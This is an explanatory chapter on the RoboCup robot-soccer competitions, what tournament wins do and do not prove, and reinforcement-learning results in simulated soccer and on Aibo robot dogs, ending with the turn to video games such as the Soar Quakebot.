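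In the simulator, a separate program controlled each player over a network. The programs could communicate only through the server, which also moved the ball, worked out collisions, and ruled on goals and balls out of play. The server's clock did not wait for the players' programs, so a slow program missed its chance to act. The simulator therefore kept four of the five properties that distinguish soccer from chess, all except raw sensor readings.

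Some of the founders doubted that a simulator could replace physical robots. Asada, Stone and colleagues (1997), in *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge*, argued that a simulator's designer has to decide how fast its clock ticks, what the players can observe and how much their wheels slip, and that no particular choice is justified. In the real world, any of these details can suddenly decide how a whole team behaves. But they admitted that building the robots was the first barrier to taking part. Each robot needed batteries, fast wheels, a way to kick, sensors, a computer and a radio, all within the size limit, and a team needed several robots. They suggested that somebody should design a standard robot so that AI researchers could test their ideas without becoming engineers.

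RoboCup grew to 90 teams from 30 countries in 1999 and 188 teams in 2002. By then it had a league for Sony's robot dogs, contests in disaster rescue and a division for schoolchildren. Humanoid robots first competed in 2002, in Fukuoka, Japan. Their events included walking, standing on one leg and taking penalty kicks, but not a full game.

### From beating Brazil to beating the champions by 2050

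Kitano and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal was to build a robot team that beats Brazil's World Cup team. They gave no date and expected the work to take decades, if not centuries. They also set a more modest goal of building a team that plays the way people do, and a first step of building teams that play reasonably well under modified rules. They compared these steps to the Mercury and Gemini missions that came before Apollo.

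By 2002 the goal had a deadline. In Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick*, Kitano described it as beating the human World Cup champions by 2050. The founders later specified that the winners must be fully autonomous humanoids and that the match must follow the official rules of FIFA, soccer's world governing body. This version no longer depends on the strength of Brazil's team, and it rules out a team of fast wheeled carts, which might have met the old goal. People now often date the 2050 goal to 1997, but the founders' article from that time does not contain it.

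Setting 2050 as the date for a match against the world champions makes the goal easier to explain and lets people ask whether the project is on schedule. But a match in 2050 cannot help researchers choose between two methods today, so they have to rely on the annual tournaments for that.

### Other robot contests

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had been holding robot contests since 1991. According to Anderson and colleagues, the early contests set specific tasks such as cleaning up a tennis court. By 1997 the tasks included serving hors d'oeuvres to an audience, and later ones asked a robot to register for a conference and take part in it. These were far beyond what any robot could do, so the organizers encouraged each team to demonstrate its own piece of the problem. The atmosphere was relaxed and people learned from each other's work, but nobody could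 say which entry was better. The tasks also changed from year to year, so there was little basis for measuring improvement.

By contrast, the Grand Challenge run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered prize money for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course. In March 2004, the best vehicle covered a little over 7 of about 140 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won the $2 million prize with a time of just under seven hours.

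Distance and time are absolute measures, so they show how much vehicles improved in nineteen months. Soccer scores cannot show this because the opponents change too. If every team doubles its speed, the scores may stay the same. But a desert course lacks the opponents and teammates that were the reason for choosing soccer.

### What a win proves

Robotics researchers often contrast competitions with experiments. In *Competitions for Benchmarking*, Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015) wrote that an experiment evaluates a specific hypothesis, while a competition usually evaluates a robot system's general abilities. *Using Competitions and Simulations*, a set of lecture slides, adds that experiments are meant to be repeatable under the same conditions, while competitions hardly ever are.

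Peter Stone, who won several RoboCup titles and also organized events, warned in *Multiagent Competitions and Research* (2003) against inferring from team A's victory over team B that A's techniques are better. Suppose A has faster motors, a better kick and a new method for choosing passes. A may have won because of its motors, despite its passing method. Nobody can credit the result to one part unless the teams are identical in every other respect. Stone tested individual methods in controlled experiments instead of offering tournament wins as evidence for them. For example, he played the same team with a technique switched on and then off.

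Gal Kaminka tried to turn the contest into such an experiment at RoboCup-98 in Paris. As Kaminka (2000) reported in *The RoboCup-98 Teamwork Evaluation Session*, 13 simulated teams each played four half-games of about five minutes against the same opponent, the 1997 champion. All players were active in the first half-game, and the organizers froze one randomly chosen player in the second. In the third they also froze a player the opponent's representative picked as the most valuable, and in the fourth the goalkeeper as well. A team whose players cover for each other should get worse more slowly as it loses members. The teams heard about the test only three days in advance and did not know the details.

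On average the teams got worse as players were frozen. Estimates for individual teams ranged from a loss of 2.5 goals per frozen player to a gain of 0.9, so one team appeared to play better with fewer players. That is almost certainly chance, since each estimate rests on four short games, and Kaminka reported that the ranking was not statistically significant. Repeating every condition forty times would give a better chance of a clear answer, though Kaminka warned that even this might not be enough. In another study that Kaminka describes, the simulated team ISIS, from the University of Southern California, played over 230 games, about half of them without messages between players. The scores did not differ significantly, but the time players took to agree on a plan clearly did, so the messages had an effect that goals were too crude a measure to detect.

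Luck also affects tournament rankings. Suppose one team would beat another in 60% of their games, with no draws. The weaker team would win a single knockout match 40% of the time, a majority of 25 games about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 games about 2% of the time. Real robots cannot play that many games in a tournament, but simulated teams can. *Simulation leagues* (2014) used a round-robin of 28,000 games among the top simulated teams of 2012 and 2013 to find out which were strongest. It then proposed a format that would rank teams more accurately with only 32 games, few enough for a day or two. A follow-up, also titled *Simulation leagues* (2014), sampled 10,000 hypothetical tournaments for each format from the recorded games. The new format came closer to the true ranking than the old ones, and RoboCup adopted it for the 2014 finals.

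This removes much of the luck and shows which team is best, but it doesn't make it any easier to tell why.

### Rules, secrets and special hardware

A contest can also push researchers toward work that is useful only for winning it. Anderson and colleagues gave the example of the small-size league, whose robots had a spinning bar that kept the ball against the robot in any direction it moved, and a kicker that sent the ball off like a struck pool ball. Neither has a counterpart in human soccer, and both were easier to develop than good decision-making. Anderson and colleagues thought the league would never ban the devices, because the teams helped write the rules and had already invested in them, and because crowds liked fast games. They also said the Sony dog league kept its robots long after Sony stopped making them, partly because the dogs looked cute.

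They found the same problem in the rescue contests. In 2005, a team could score several times for one simulated victim by detecting it with different sensors. An operator who had already seen the victim through the robot's camera could collect more points by pointing a heat sensor and a carbon dioxide sensor at the same spot. Buying sensors was therefore a better strategy than making the robot find victims by itself.

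They tried to solve this problem by testing each robot on a wide range of tasks. In the 2009 HuroCup, a humanoid robot contest they helped organize, each robot had to enter eight events, including a sprint, an obstacle run, penalty kicks and weight lifting, and the organizers added up the scores. Strong arm motors help in weight lifting but make the robot top-heavy in the sprint, so a device that is good for only one event tends not to raise the total score.

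Stone also worried about money and secrecy. If a team wins with expensive equipment, others may have to buy it, and universities may drop out. This had happened in chess, where a few leaders built special hardware that newcomers could not match. Prize money gives teams a reason to hide what works. RoboCup offered none, and gave its scientific awards at least as much status as its championships. Stone conceded that competitive spirit could still easily take over.

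### What researchers get from competing

Stone nevertheless concluded that the benefits outweighed the hazards. In a contest, the whole system, from the camera to the strategy, has to work by a fixed date, while a laboratory can study passing for years without having to get a robot to the ball. In preparing for tournaments, Stone's group found problems it might otherwise have overlooked, and some of its general methods began as solutions to them. Contests also make failures public. Anderson and colleagues noted that scientists seldom publish what went wrong, whereas everyone in the hall can see when a robot doesn't move.

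Contests also supply opponents. A researcher who wants to test a new technique often has to write the opposing team too, and may be tempted to write a weak one. After a RoboCup, there are dozens of teams that other people have worked hard on. Teams in the simulation league regularly published parts of their code, which made it much easier for newcomers to start but made the results harder to interpret. For example, the 2002 runner-up, Everest from the Beijing Institute of Technology, was built on the 2001 code of the champion, Tsinghua University.

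Reusing code lets the competition move on to harder questions. According to Stone, the teams with the best basic sensing and movement won the simulation and small-size leagues in 1997. A year later several teams had caught up in these skills, so the teams differed more in their general methods. For this reason Stone wanted the same contest to run several times, but with small rule changes each year so that returning teams would have to solve something new along with the newcomers. RoboCup did this by removing the walls around the field and the markers that robots used to locate themselves, and by enlarging the pitch. Each change makes the task more realistic but makes comparison with earlier years less exact. This is again the conflict between a landmark project and a standard problem, and RoboCup has mostly favored the landmark.

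There is no controlled evidence that RoboCup made AI or robotics advance faster, and the support for that claim comes mainly from participants. *RoboCup and its role in the history and future of AI* (AIhub, 2021), written by one of them, credits it with hundreds of papers and theses and with bringing thousands of researchers and developers into the field. This is plausible, but many of those people might have gone into robotics anyway. The evidence that RoboCup supplied problems, opponents and recruits is much stronger than the evidence that its scores are good measurements. Researchers who used the soccer simulator for learning experiments, as Stone did, relied on many repeated trials under fixed conditions rather than tournament results.

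### Incheon 2026 and the shared robot

RoboCup 2026 ended on July 5 in Incheon, South Korea. It drew 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, as 陈 (Chen, 2026) reported in *2026机器人世界杯收官*. On the last day, teams of eleven humanoid robots played each other for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0, as the RoboCup Federation reported in *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

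The Federation called the robots full-sized. Electronics For You's *RoboCup advances autonomous robot football* describes them as 95 cm tall, playing for 45 minutes on a field scaled to their height. It also gives 4–0 as the score of an earlier final between the same two teams, so it's unclear which match ended 4–0. Either way, 22 robots played without human control, a large advance on the single humanoids that took penalty kicks in 2002.

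Both teams used robots from Booster Robotics, a company in Beijing. According to the company's press release, which Begeek carried as *Les robots humanoïdes de Booster Robotics remportent tous les titres de champion* (2026), 38 of 59 teams used its robots, and teams using them won the titles in all three size divisions. The figure of 59 evidently covers only the humanoid soccer teams. A year earlier, only five teams had chosen Chinese robots, according to China Radio International's *Chinesisches Team gewinnt die Robotik-Weltmeisterschaft RoboCup 2026* (2026). In the final of the large division, Tsinghua University beat another Chinese team 6–2.

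Asada, Stone and others had asked for a standard robot in 1997, and some leagues had adopted one before 2026. The rules required identical robots in the Sony dog league and the small humanoid Nao in the later Standard Platform League, so that only the code differed, as The Conversation's *Australian robots are victorious in the other soccer World Cup* explains. In 2026 most humanoid teams bought the same make of robot by choice.

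Booster argues that standard hardware saves teams from repeating work others have already done. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws global attention*, quotes the company as saying that a consensus on standard hardware is emerging, and reports its view that the leading teams can now concentrate on vision, quick decisions and teamwork. Booster has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the robots, but the jump from five teams to 38 does suggest that many teams agree.

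Shared hardware makes a match a slightly better experiment, because when B-Human beats HTWK with the same robot model, the motors cannot be the reason. But the two programs still differ in many ways, and a single match is limited evidence of which is better.

The Bit-Bots, a team from Hamburg, came second in the small division. They write in *World Cup in Incheon* that four teams arrived with much more powerful robots than they had registered. The Bit-Bots won six of their eight games and lost the other two, including the final, to teams with the stronger model, so hardware still decided games. Another manufacturer, High Torque, lent the Bit-Bots their robots and gave them a working kick the day before they left, so part of a team's skill could now come from its supplier.

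The Bit-Bots' other troubles would have been familiar in 1997. Their vision system kept mistaking the silver feet of their own robots for balls. The team covered the feet with black tape, took new training pictures and switched to a better image-recognition model. The tape solved the problem only for that tournament, but the new pictures and model improved the vision system itself.

Buying robots also leaves the design of the body to a few companies. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* describes Booster as trying to own the platform that teams run on, and says the gap between these robots and human players is still huge. In 2003, Stone objected to making every team use the same robot because some of the interesting research is in creating the hardware. No robot can yet keep up with a World Cup player, and better software will not enable a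 95 cm robot to do so.

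## What learning methods achieved in robot soccer

In the simulation league, programs made the decisions of a soccer player without having to control cameras and motors, so researchers could use it to test how much of soccer a program can learn by trial and error. In the 2000s, no program learned the whole game at once. The successful projects chose one part of the game, represented it in a form that made learning easier, and had the program practice it thousands of times.

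### Keepaway as a learning problem

Stone and colleagues studied keepaway, a smaller part of the game. In the basic version, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a square of 20 by 20 meters. An episode of play ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. A coach program puts both takers in one corner and a keeper in each of the others, gives one keeper the ball and starts the next episode. Keepaway is much simpler than a match because the keepers never have to weigh attack against defense, but it still has the simulator's noise, time pressure and partial view of the field.

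The simulator accepts a basic command from each player every tenth of a second, such as a turn by some angle or a kick with some power and direction. The keepers learned only to choose among macro-actions, which are ready-made sequences of these commands, such as "pass to the nearest teammate". The macro-actions used skills from CMUnited-99, the team that won the simulation league in 1999.

Only the keeper with the ball made decisions. It could hold the ball out of the takers' reach, or pass to the nearer or the farther teammate. The other keepers followed a fixed rule in which whoever could reach a loose ball first went for it and the rest looked for open space. The takers also followed a fixed rule, which made both of them run at the ball because there were only two.

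The keeper based its decision on 13 numbers, the state variables:

- the distance from each of the five players to the center of the square (5)
- the distance from the keeper with the ball to each teammate (2) and to each taker (2)
- the distance from each teammate to the nearest taker (2)
- for each teammate, the angle between the line of the pass and the taker closest to that line (2)

A keeper's reward was the number of time steps since its last decision. Every episode eventually ends, so the rewards need no discounting, and the Q-value of an action is the expected number of further steps for which the keepers will hold the ball.

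The learning method was Sarsa, which updates its estimate for one action using its estimate for the action the agent takes next. Suppose a keeper estimates that its team will keep the ball for 60 more steps if it passes. It passes, makes its next decision 15 steps later, and estimates 65 more steps for the action it then takes. The target for the first estimate is 15 + 65 = 80, so the error is 20. With a step size of 0.125, the value Stone and colleagues used, the estimate rises by 2.5 to 62.5. Each keeper kept its own estimates because the simulator's rules prevent teammates from pooling what they have learned.

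A table could not cover 13 continuous variables, so the keepers stored their estimates with tile coding. Stone and colleagues laid 32 overlapping rows of tiles along each variable, each shifted by 1/32 of a tile. A tile was about 3 meters wide for distances and 10 degrees wide for angles. At any moment 13 × 32 = 416 tiles were active, one in each row, and the estimate for an action was the sum of their weights. Two situations that differed by 0.3 meters in one distance shared about 29 of the 32 tiles for that variable, and two that differed by 3 meters shared none.

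Each row covers only one variable, so the estimate is the sum of 13 separate contributions. It has the same weakness as the weighted sum for the balancing pole, since it cannot represent that a nearby taker matters only when the passing angle is narrow.

### How long the keepers held the ball

Stone and colleagues first let every player see the whole field without noise. The keepers learned to hold the ball for about 15 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds under a simple hand-coded policy.

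They then restored the simulator's normal conditions, in which a player sees only a 90-degree cone and judges distant objects less precisely. Each player remembered where it had last seen everyone, and its confidence in each remembered position fell by 1% with every step. Once confidence fell below half, after about seven seconds, the player treated the position as unknown. Another fixed rule made a keeper hold the ball and look around when it had lost track of its teammates.

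| Keepers' policy, three against two | Average possession in seconds |
|---|---|
| Always hold | 4.9 |
| Choose at random | 6.1 |
| Hand-coded, first version | 8.2 |
| Hand-coded, tuned | 9.6 |
| Learned, range of six runs | 9.6 to 11.1 |

The hand-coded policy scored each teammate by its distance from the nearest taker and the width of the passing angle. It passed to the highest-scoring teammate if the score was above a threshold, and otherwise held the ball. The first version used educated guesses for the threshold and the relative weight of distance and angle, and the tuned version used the best of about 30 combinations of the two.

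Learning therefore clearly beat a quick attempt by hand and roughly matched a careful one. Stone and colleagues said they were somewhat disappointed that the gap was not larger. They argued that learning at least saves the tuning, but this is only partly true, because the keepers benefited from earlier experiments in which the team had tried several step sizes and ways of representing the state.

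The learned policies leveled off after about 25 hours of simulated time. At ten seconds each, that is about 9,000 episodes, or somewhat more, since the early ones were shorter. Stone and colleagues give 360 episodes per hour in one place and 600 in another, but 600 is a mistake because only 360 ten-second episodes fit into an hour. The simulator ran five or six times faster than real time, so a run took four or five hours.

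They also compared hand-coding and learning on fields of different sizes. The figures for learning are averages over six policies, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Side of the square field | Learned (seconds) | Hand-coded (seconds) | Learned minus hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 3.7 (0.4) | 2.7 | +1.0 |
| 15 meters | 7.4 (0.9) | 6.1 | +1.3 |
| 20 meters | 10.4 (0.4) | 9.6 | +0.8 |
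| 25 meters | 14.8 (0.3) | 15.4 | −0.6 |
| 30 meters | 18.2 (1.1) | 19.8 | −1.6 |

Hand-coded keepers did better on the two large fields, and learned keepers did better on the three smaller ones. On a large field, a person can see that a keeper should wait until the takers are close, then pass to the teammate they have left open. On a small field, the hand-coded keepers passed too often and lost the ball. The learned keepers held on until the takers closed in from both sides, then spun around and passed toward their two teammates, who tended to stand close together on the far side. If the first one missed the ball, the second could usually still get it.

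The comparison was somewhat uneven because the learners trained afresh on each field, while the hand-coded policy apparently kept the settings that suited the 20-meter field. The hand-coded policy's wins on the large fields are therefore more impressive, and its losses on the small fields are weaker evidence against it. Even so, the results suggest that learning helps most where people have no good intuition about the task.

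### Harder versions and a shared benchmark

Q-learning eventually gave similar results, but it needed 40 to 50 simulated hours where Sarsa needed 15 to 20, and its five runs varied more than Sarsa's. One would expect this, because off-policy learning with function approximation can be unstable.

Stone and colleagues also tried larger teams, and the learned keepers beat all the comparison policies with four against three and with five against four. Training took roughly 15 simulated hours for three keepers, 30 for four and 70 for five. The number of state variables rose only from 13 to 19 to 25, so the size of the game's description was not the main obstacle. If the time kept doubling with each extra pair of players, learning eleven-against-ten keepaway, which is still not full soccer, would take about 4,500 simulated hours.

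Some of the difficulty came from the keepers learning at the same time. A keeper starting from nothing learned much faster when the other two used policies they had already learned. When two keepers started from nothing, they took about as long as three. The value of a pass depends on what the receiver does next, so it keeps changing while teammates are still learning. The final quality was about the same in every case.

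These experiments were hard for other researchers to repeat because each group had to write players that could intercept and pass. Differences in those skills could also hide differences between learning methods. Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues turned the testbed into a benchmark in *Keepaway Soccer* by publishing code for everything except the learning algorithm. Two graduate students who had never worked on keepaway got the supplied players running within minutes.

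They used it to compare three kinds of function approximation, each with Sarsa and 30 simulated hours of training. Tile coding reached an average of 15.7 seconds over 24 runs. Radial basis functions, a smooth variant in which a tile's influence fades with distance instead of stopping at an edge, reached 14.2 seconds over 40 runs. Small neural networks with one layer of 20 hidden units reached 10.1 seconds over 20 runs, not far above the 8.3 seconds of the supplied hand-coded policy. These times are not comparable with the earlier ones because the players could see in all directions and had different basic skills.

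In principle, a neural network can represent the interactions between variables that this form of tile coding misses. Stone and his co-authors had not tried to optimize the networks' settings, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks in general. But anyone who relied on it at the time would have had a good reason to choose tile coding.

### The Brainstormers and "win the match"

Martin Riedmiller founded the Brainstormers, a simulation team, at the University of Karlsruhe in 1998. In *Karlsruhe Brainstormers* (2001), Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues described their long-term goal as a system that would only need to be told "win the match" and would learn everything else. In *Intelligence scores goals* (2016), Riedmiller recalled that the team lost its first matches 0–19, 0–26 and 0–23.

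The size of the problem put the full goal out of reach. Riedmiller and colleagues counted 108 × 50 places for each of the 22 players and the ball, which gives about 10⁸⁶ arrangements before speeds and stamina are included, compared with 10²⁰ positions in backgammon. A player without the ball has more than 300 basic commands available in each step, so a team of eleven has over 10²⁷ combinations. An agent rewarded only for winning would get one signal at the end of a 6,000-step match and would have to work out which of its thousands of commands had led to the win.

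They therefore split the game into what they called moves, sequences of basic commands that each have a goal, such as intercepting the ball. A move ends when it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. An agent that chooses between moves has fewer options and makes fewer decisions, and it can learn each move separately.

Kicking was one of the first moves that players learned this way. In the simulator, a player reaches high ball speeds by kicking several times in a row without losing control. The learner could choose among 500 kicks (100 directions and 5 strengths) and 36 turns. It received a penalty of 0.002 for each step and 1 for losing the ball, so it tried to be quick but, above all, to keep the ball. A neural network estimated the total penalty to expect from each situation. After about two hours of learning, the player would pull the ball back, turn if necessary and accelerate the ball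 in stages. It succeeded about 95% of the time at the highest speed, 2.5 meters per second. The competition team of 2000 used learned versions of all its basic moves, including interception and dribbling, and finished second at RoboCup that year.

Riedmiller and colleagues then tried to have players learn tactics. Two attackers learned when to pass, dribble, shoot or run into space against defenders with a fixed policy. They scored in 85% of attempts against one defender and 55% against two. A policy of getting the ball and trying to score succeeded in 35% and 10% of attempts, but it is a weak comparison because it makes no use of the teammate. In 2000 the team could not yet use the learned tactics in matches, so its competition players chose between moves using a simple priority ranking and an estimate of each move's chance of success.

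### Learning to win the ball

The Brainstormers developed their best-documented skill after Riedmiller's group had moved to Osnabrück. In *A Case Study on Improving Defense Behavior in Soccer Simulation 2D*, Gabel, Riedmiller and Trost wanted a player that could harass a dribbling opponent and take the ball. Until then, the nearest player had simply run at the opponent and failed in almost two thirds of its attempts.

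The learner received nine numbers: the distance to the opponent, the learner's own velocity in two directions, the opponent's speed, the ball's position in two coordinates, the direction each player was facing, and an angle that showed whether the learner stood between the opponent and the goal. It had 76 actions, each a dash of a certain power or a turn of a certain angle. These actions are much closer to the basic commands than the keepers' choice between holding and passing.

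Each practice duel started from one of 5,000 randomly generated situations, with the learner near an opponent with the ball, and lasted at most 35 steps, or 3.5 seconds. In the version that Gabel and Riedmiller (2009) describe in *Brainstormers 2D*, each step carried a penalty of 0.05, winning the ball added no penalty, and failure carried a penalty of 1. If the learner won the ball after 12 steps, the starting situation received a penalty of 0.6, and the situation two steps before the end received 0.1.

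A neural network with 18 hidden units learned to predict these costs. Gabel and colleagues stored the situations that the player met and the costs that followed, and retrained the network on all the stored data after every 250 new situations. To choose an action, the player used the simulator's known rules to estimate where each of the 76 actions would take it, and picked the one that led to the situation with the lowest predicted cost. These estimates were rough because the player could not predict the opponent's next move.

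The learner needed other teams' programs to practice against. Of 16 teams whose programs had been public since RoboCup 2006, only five were usable. Others crashed or immediately kicked the ball away instead of dribbling. Gabel and colleagues added two older champion teams.

The player learned to win the ball in over 80% of midfield duels against WrightEagle, a Chinese team, and failed outright in fewer than 5%. The rest were draws because time ran out or the opponent kicked the ball away under pressure. Against other opponents and elsewhere on the field, the player failed in at most 20% of duels. These figures come from two-player duels in which the learner could see everything. They are not directly comparable with the old rule's failures, because in a match the opponent can also pass.

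Gabel and colleagues counted about 66 such duels per match and estimated that the skill wins the ball at least 30 times a game, assuming that only half of them succeed. The Brainstormers used the skill when they became world champions in 2007 and 2008, and they considered it crucial to both titles. They had lost the 2006 final to WrightEagle and then trained against WrightEagle's published program before winning in 2007. But they had also won in 2005, before they had the skill, and they did not report matches with it switched on and off, which is how Stone tested individual methods. The duels are good evidence that the player learned to tackle, but it is less clear how much the tackling contributed to the titles.

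Gabel and colleagues also expected to retrain the learned skill before each tournament, because opponents change their dribbling. In 2009, Gabel and Riedmiller reported that adapting to a new version of the simulator would take up most of their resources and probably leave none for new learning methods.

The Brainstormers also had a team of wheeled robots, which won the world championship in 2006 and 2007. One of the robots learned to dribble in less than an hour on the real machine, using neural fitted Q iteration, a method that retrains a network on all stored experience. Riedmiller considered its dribbling better than any the team had programmed by hand.

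### Layered learning

At Carnegie Mellon University, Stone and Veloso had already developed a method for dividing the game into parts. *Layered Learning* (Stone and Veloso, 2000) describes this method for tasks that are too hard to learn directly. People divide the task into layers, from simple to complex, and a program learns each layer separately. What it learns in one layer helps it in the next by supplying training examples or features, or by narrowing the choice of actions.

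Their soccer players had three layers:

1. **Interception.** A small neural network learned what angle to turn to meet a moving ball, given the ball's distance, its angle and its distance a quarter of a second earlier. With about 750 training examples, the player stopped 91% of the shots that were on target, about as many as with a formula worked out by hand.
2. **Judging a pass.** The players practiced passing among teammates and opponents who all used the learned interception skill. From 174 features, a decision tree (a series of learned yes-or-no tests) predicted whether a pass would arrive. Passes to a random teammate succeeded 51% of the time and passes to the teammate the tree rated best 65%. When the tree was most confident, the figure was 79%.
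3. **Choosing a pass.** The players learned by reinforcement learning, during games, whom to pass to and when to shoot. They did not have to consider the positions of all 22 players, only their own rough position and the tree's judgment of each pass. The learning team outscored an otherwise identical team that passed at random.

The last comparison is clean, but the opponent was weak, and the result does not show how the learned choice compares with a good hand-written one.

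Stone and Veloso argued that the game was too hard to learn directly, citing two attempts with genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and random variation. The first group had to write the basic skills by hand and won two of its four games at RoboCup-97. The second let its players learn directly from their senses and was eliminated in the first round the next year. These results showed that direct learning was beyond the methods and computers of the time, though two failures with one method don't prove that it is impossible.

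The players described in Stone and Veloso's *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents* belonged to the teams that won the simulation league in 1998 and 1999. Stone and Veloso offered these wins as supporting evidence, not proof, and credited them partly to sound basic skills and the way the team organized its roles.

### A faster walk for robot dogs

All the learners described so far, except the Brainstormers' dribbling robot, practiced in simulation. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, taught Sony's Aibo robot dogs to walk faster by training entirely on the real robots, because there was no accurate simulator.

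People had already written a gait in which each foot follows half an ellipse and diagonally opposite legs move together. Twelve numbers describe it, such as the length of the ellipse, the height of the body and the time a foot spends on the ground. The robot had to find better values for them. Unlike Q-learning, the method uses no states or Q-values. It directly adjusts the twelve numbers, which are the policy.

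In each round, the computer made 15 variants of the current gait by raising, lowering or keeping each number at random. Three dogs walked back and forth between landmarks and timed themselves over the distance three times with each variant. For each number, the computer then compared the average scores of the variants that raised it, lowered it and kept it the same. If the variants with a longer step averaged 240, those with a shorter step 210 and those with an unchanged step 220, the computer lengthened the step. It adjusted all twelve numbers in this way and started the next round.

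After 23 rounds, which took about three hours and just over 1,000 walks, the dogs reached 291 millimeters per second. The team's own hand-tuned gait had reached 245, and the fastest hand-tuned gait from any team had reached 254. People only had to change the batteries, about once an hour. Kohl and Stone had assumed that a good trot always keeps two feet on the ground, but the best gait was set to keep each foot on the ground only 43% of the time. Slides for Kohl and Stone's *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* also list a gait of 296 millimeters per second that another group had learned independently.

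The result depended heavily on where the search began. When it started from random values, the dogs moved violently and often broke down. Slightly tuned values led to a speed of 186 millimeters per second, finely tuned values to 260, and roughly tuned values to 291. Kohl and Stone explained the lower speed from finely tuned values by a local maximum, a gait that every small change makes worse although a better gait exists further away. A person therefore had to tune the starting gait, but not so finely that the search got stuck.

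### What people still supplied by hand

In each project, people decided in advance what the learner would perceive, what it could do, and which part of the problem it would work on.

| System | What people supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Keepaway | 13 state variables, the macro-actions, all movement without the ball | When to hold the ball and whom to pass to |
| Brainstormers' defense | 9 inputs, practice situations, the decision to start a duel | Which way to turn and how hard to run |
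| Layered learning | The three layers and a learning method for each | Interception, judgment of passes, choice of passes |
| Aibo gait | The shape of the walk, 12 adjustable numbers, a rough starting point | Better values for the 12 numbers |

Stone and colleagues tested how much the choice of features mattered. Keepers that received only the five variables used by the hand-coded policy learned as well as those with all 13, and two additional angles did no harm. But when they added two variables of random numbers, some runs went as well as before while others failed early and never recovered. The features did not have to be perfect, but designers had to leave out useless ones. These learners would have had great difficulty learning from camera images, because most of the details in an image have no bearing on the next pass.

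Macro-actions save even more work. If a good pass took three basic commands in a row, a player with the 536 commands of the Brainstormers' kicking exercise would have about 154 million sequences to choose from, while a keeper with macro-actions has three options. But the macro-actions only let a keeper pass straight to a teammate, so it could never learn to play the ball into space for the teammate to run onto. Stone and colleagues suggested this for later work.

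Dividing the game into subtasks also changes the objective. Time in possession is a sensible reward in a drill, but a team that only keeps the ball will never score. In these projects, a programmer usually decided when keeping the ball was worthwhile. In 2000, Stone's competition team played a version of keepaway with all eleven players and came third, but its keepaway policy was hand-coded.

Relying on human knowledge was no drawback for a team that wanted to win a tournament, since it let the keepers learn in thousands of episodes and the dogs in three hours. But it meant that applying the methods to a new problem would take another round of the same labor. Stone and Veloso named the hand-made division of the task as one of the main limitations of layered learning, and called the automatic discovery of such divisions an open problem.

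By 2016, Riedmiller was working at DeepMind. Looking back, Riedmiller asked whether the Brainstormers had kept their promise, and whether they had been right to compute the state of the game before choosing actions. Their wheeled robots had calculated the ball's position in centimeters, and Riedmiller wondered whether a robot needs to know that to drive to the ball.

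## Why researchers turned from robots to video games

Building a team of robots takes money, engineers and spare parts, and writing a realistic simulator takes a lot of time. By the late 1990s, researchers could buy a video game with a detailed virtual world for about $50. They had two arguments for moving their experiments into games, which people often treat as one.

The application argument is that games need convincing human-like characters, so the games industry will reward progress toward human-level AI. John Laird of the University of Michigan made the best-known case for this argument. The testbed argument is that games are convenient places to run experiments, whether or not game companies want the results. The later work on Atari games relies on this second argument.

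### From simulated pilots to game characters

In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) complained that AI had split into specialized areas and that almost nobody was still trying to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. They thought this was because hardly any application needed one. A narrow program is cheaper and usually works well enough, so researchers who wanted to work on human-level AI had to find a task that needed more than narrow programs.

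Laird's group had found such a task in 1991, in military training. Training four pilots for an attack mission can require more than twenty aircraft as well as air controllers, and the US military had no facility with twenty manned simulators. Programs could fly the other aircraft if they behaved like pilots, which meant knowing the doctrine, coordinating with each other, reacting quickly and changing their plans in mid-flight. With colleagues at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon, the group demonstrated fully autonomous simulated aircraft in 1997. But the simulators were expensive to work with, the researchers had to learn military tactics first, and most of the funding was for delivering systems rather than research.

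In late 1997 the researchers started looking for another application and settled on computer games like Quake and StarCraft, in which the computer creates a world and fills it with characters. An enemy has to find its way around and guess what the player is planning. A partner has to cooperate with the player, and a shopkeeper in a role-playing game should ideally hold a conversation. The researchers excluded chess and Go because, in their view, those games call on only a few human abilities, such as search.

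Laird and van Lent expected competition to force game companies to turn to academic AI. Companies competed on realism, and the race for better graphics seemed to be nearly over, so they would start to compete on the quality of their characters. Most characters ran on finite state machines, which are lists of behaviors with fixed rules for switching between them, such as "patrol until you see the player, then attack". Laird and van Lent thought that this technique would not scale up to human-like behavior. A 2001 article in *AI Magazine* made the same argument under the same title.

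Researchers had practical reasons to turn to video games. A game cost $49.95, ran reliably and sometimes came with an interface for outside programs, and experts on it were easy to find. Laird had used robots in 1990, but *Research in Human-Level AI Using Computer Games*, a 2002 article about his group's work, explains that robotics requires solving many hard problems of sensing and movement that have little to do with the cognitive side of intelligence.

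### How the Soar Quakebot chose its actions

The group's main demonstration was the Soar Quakebot, a program that plays Quake II against people. In the version it played, players run through rooms and hallways, collect weapons and first-aid items, and try to shoot each other. The program ran on Soar, a general decision-making system that Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom had described in 1987. Soar, which descends directly from Newell and Simon's ideas, stores knowledge as if-then rules, describes the situation as a state, and acts by choosing operators.

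As Laird explained in *It Knows What You're Going To Do*, Soar repeats the same cycle 30 to 50 times a second:

1. **Sensing.** Soar receives what the bot can currently see and hear, along with its health, weapons and position.
2. **Proposing and comparing.** All rules that match the situation act at once. One might classify the bot's health as low, another might propose fetching a first-aid item, and a third might prefer the nearer of two items. This continues until no rule has anything to add.
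3. **Selecting.** A fixed procedure uses these preferences to pick an operator.
4. **Applying.** Further rules carry out the chosen operator.
5. **Output.** Commands such as turn, move or shoot go to the game.

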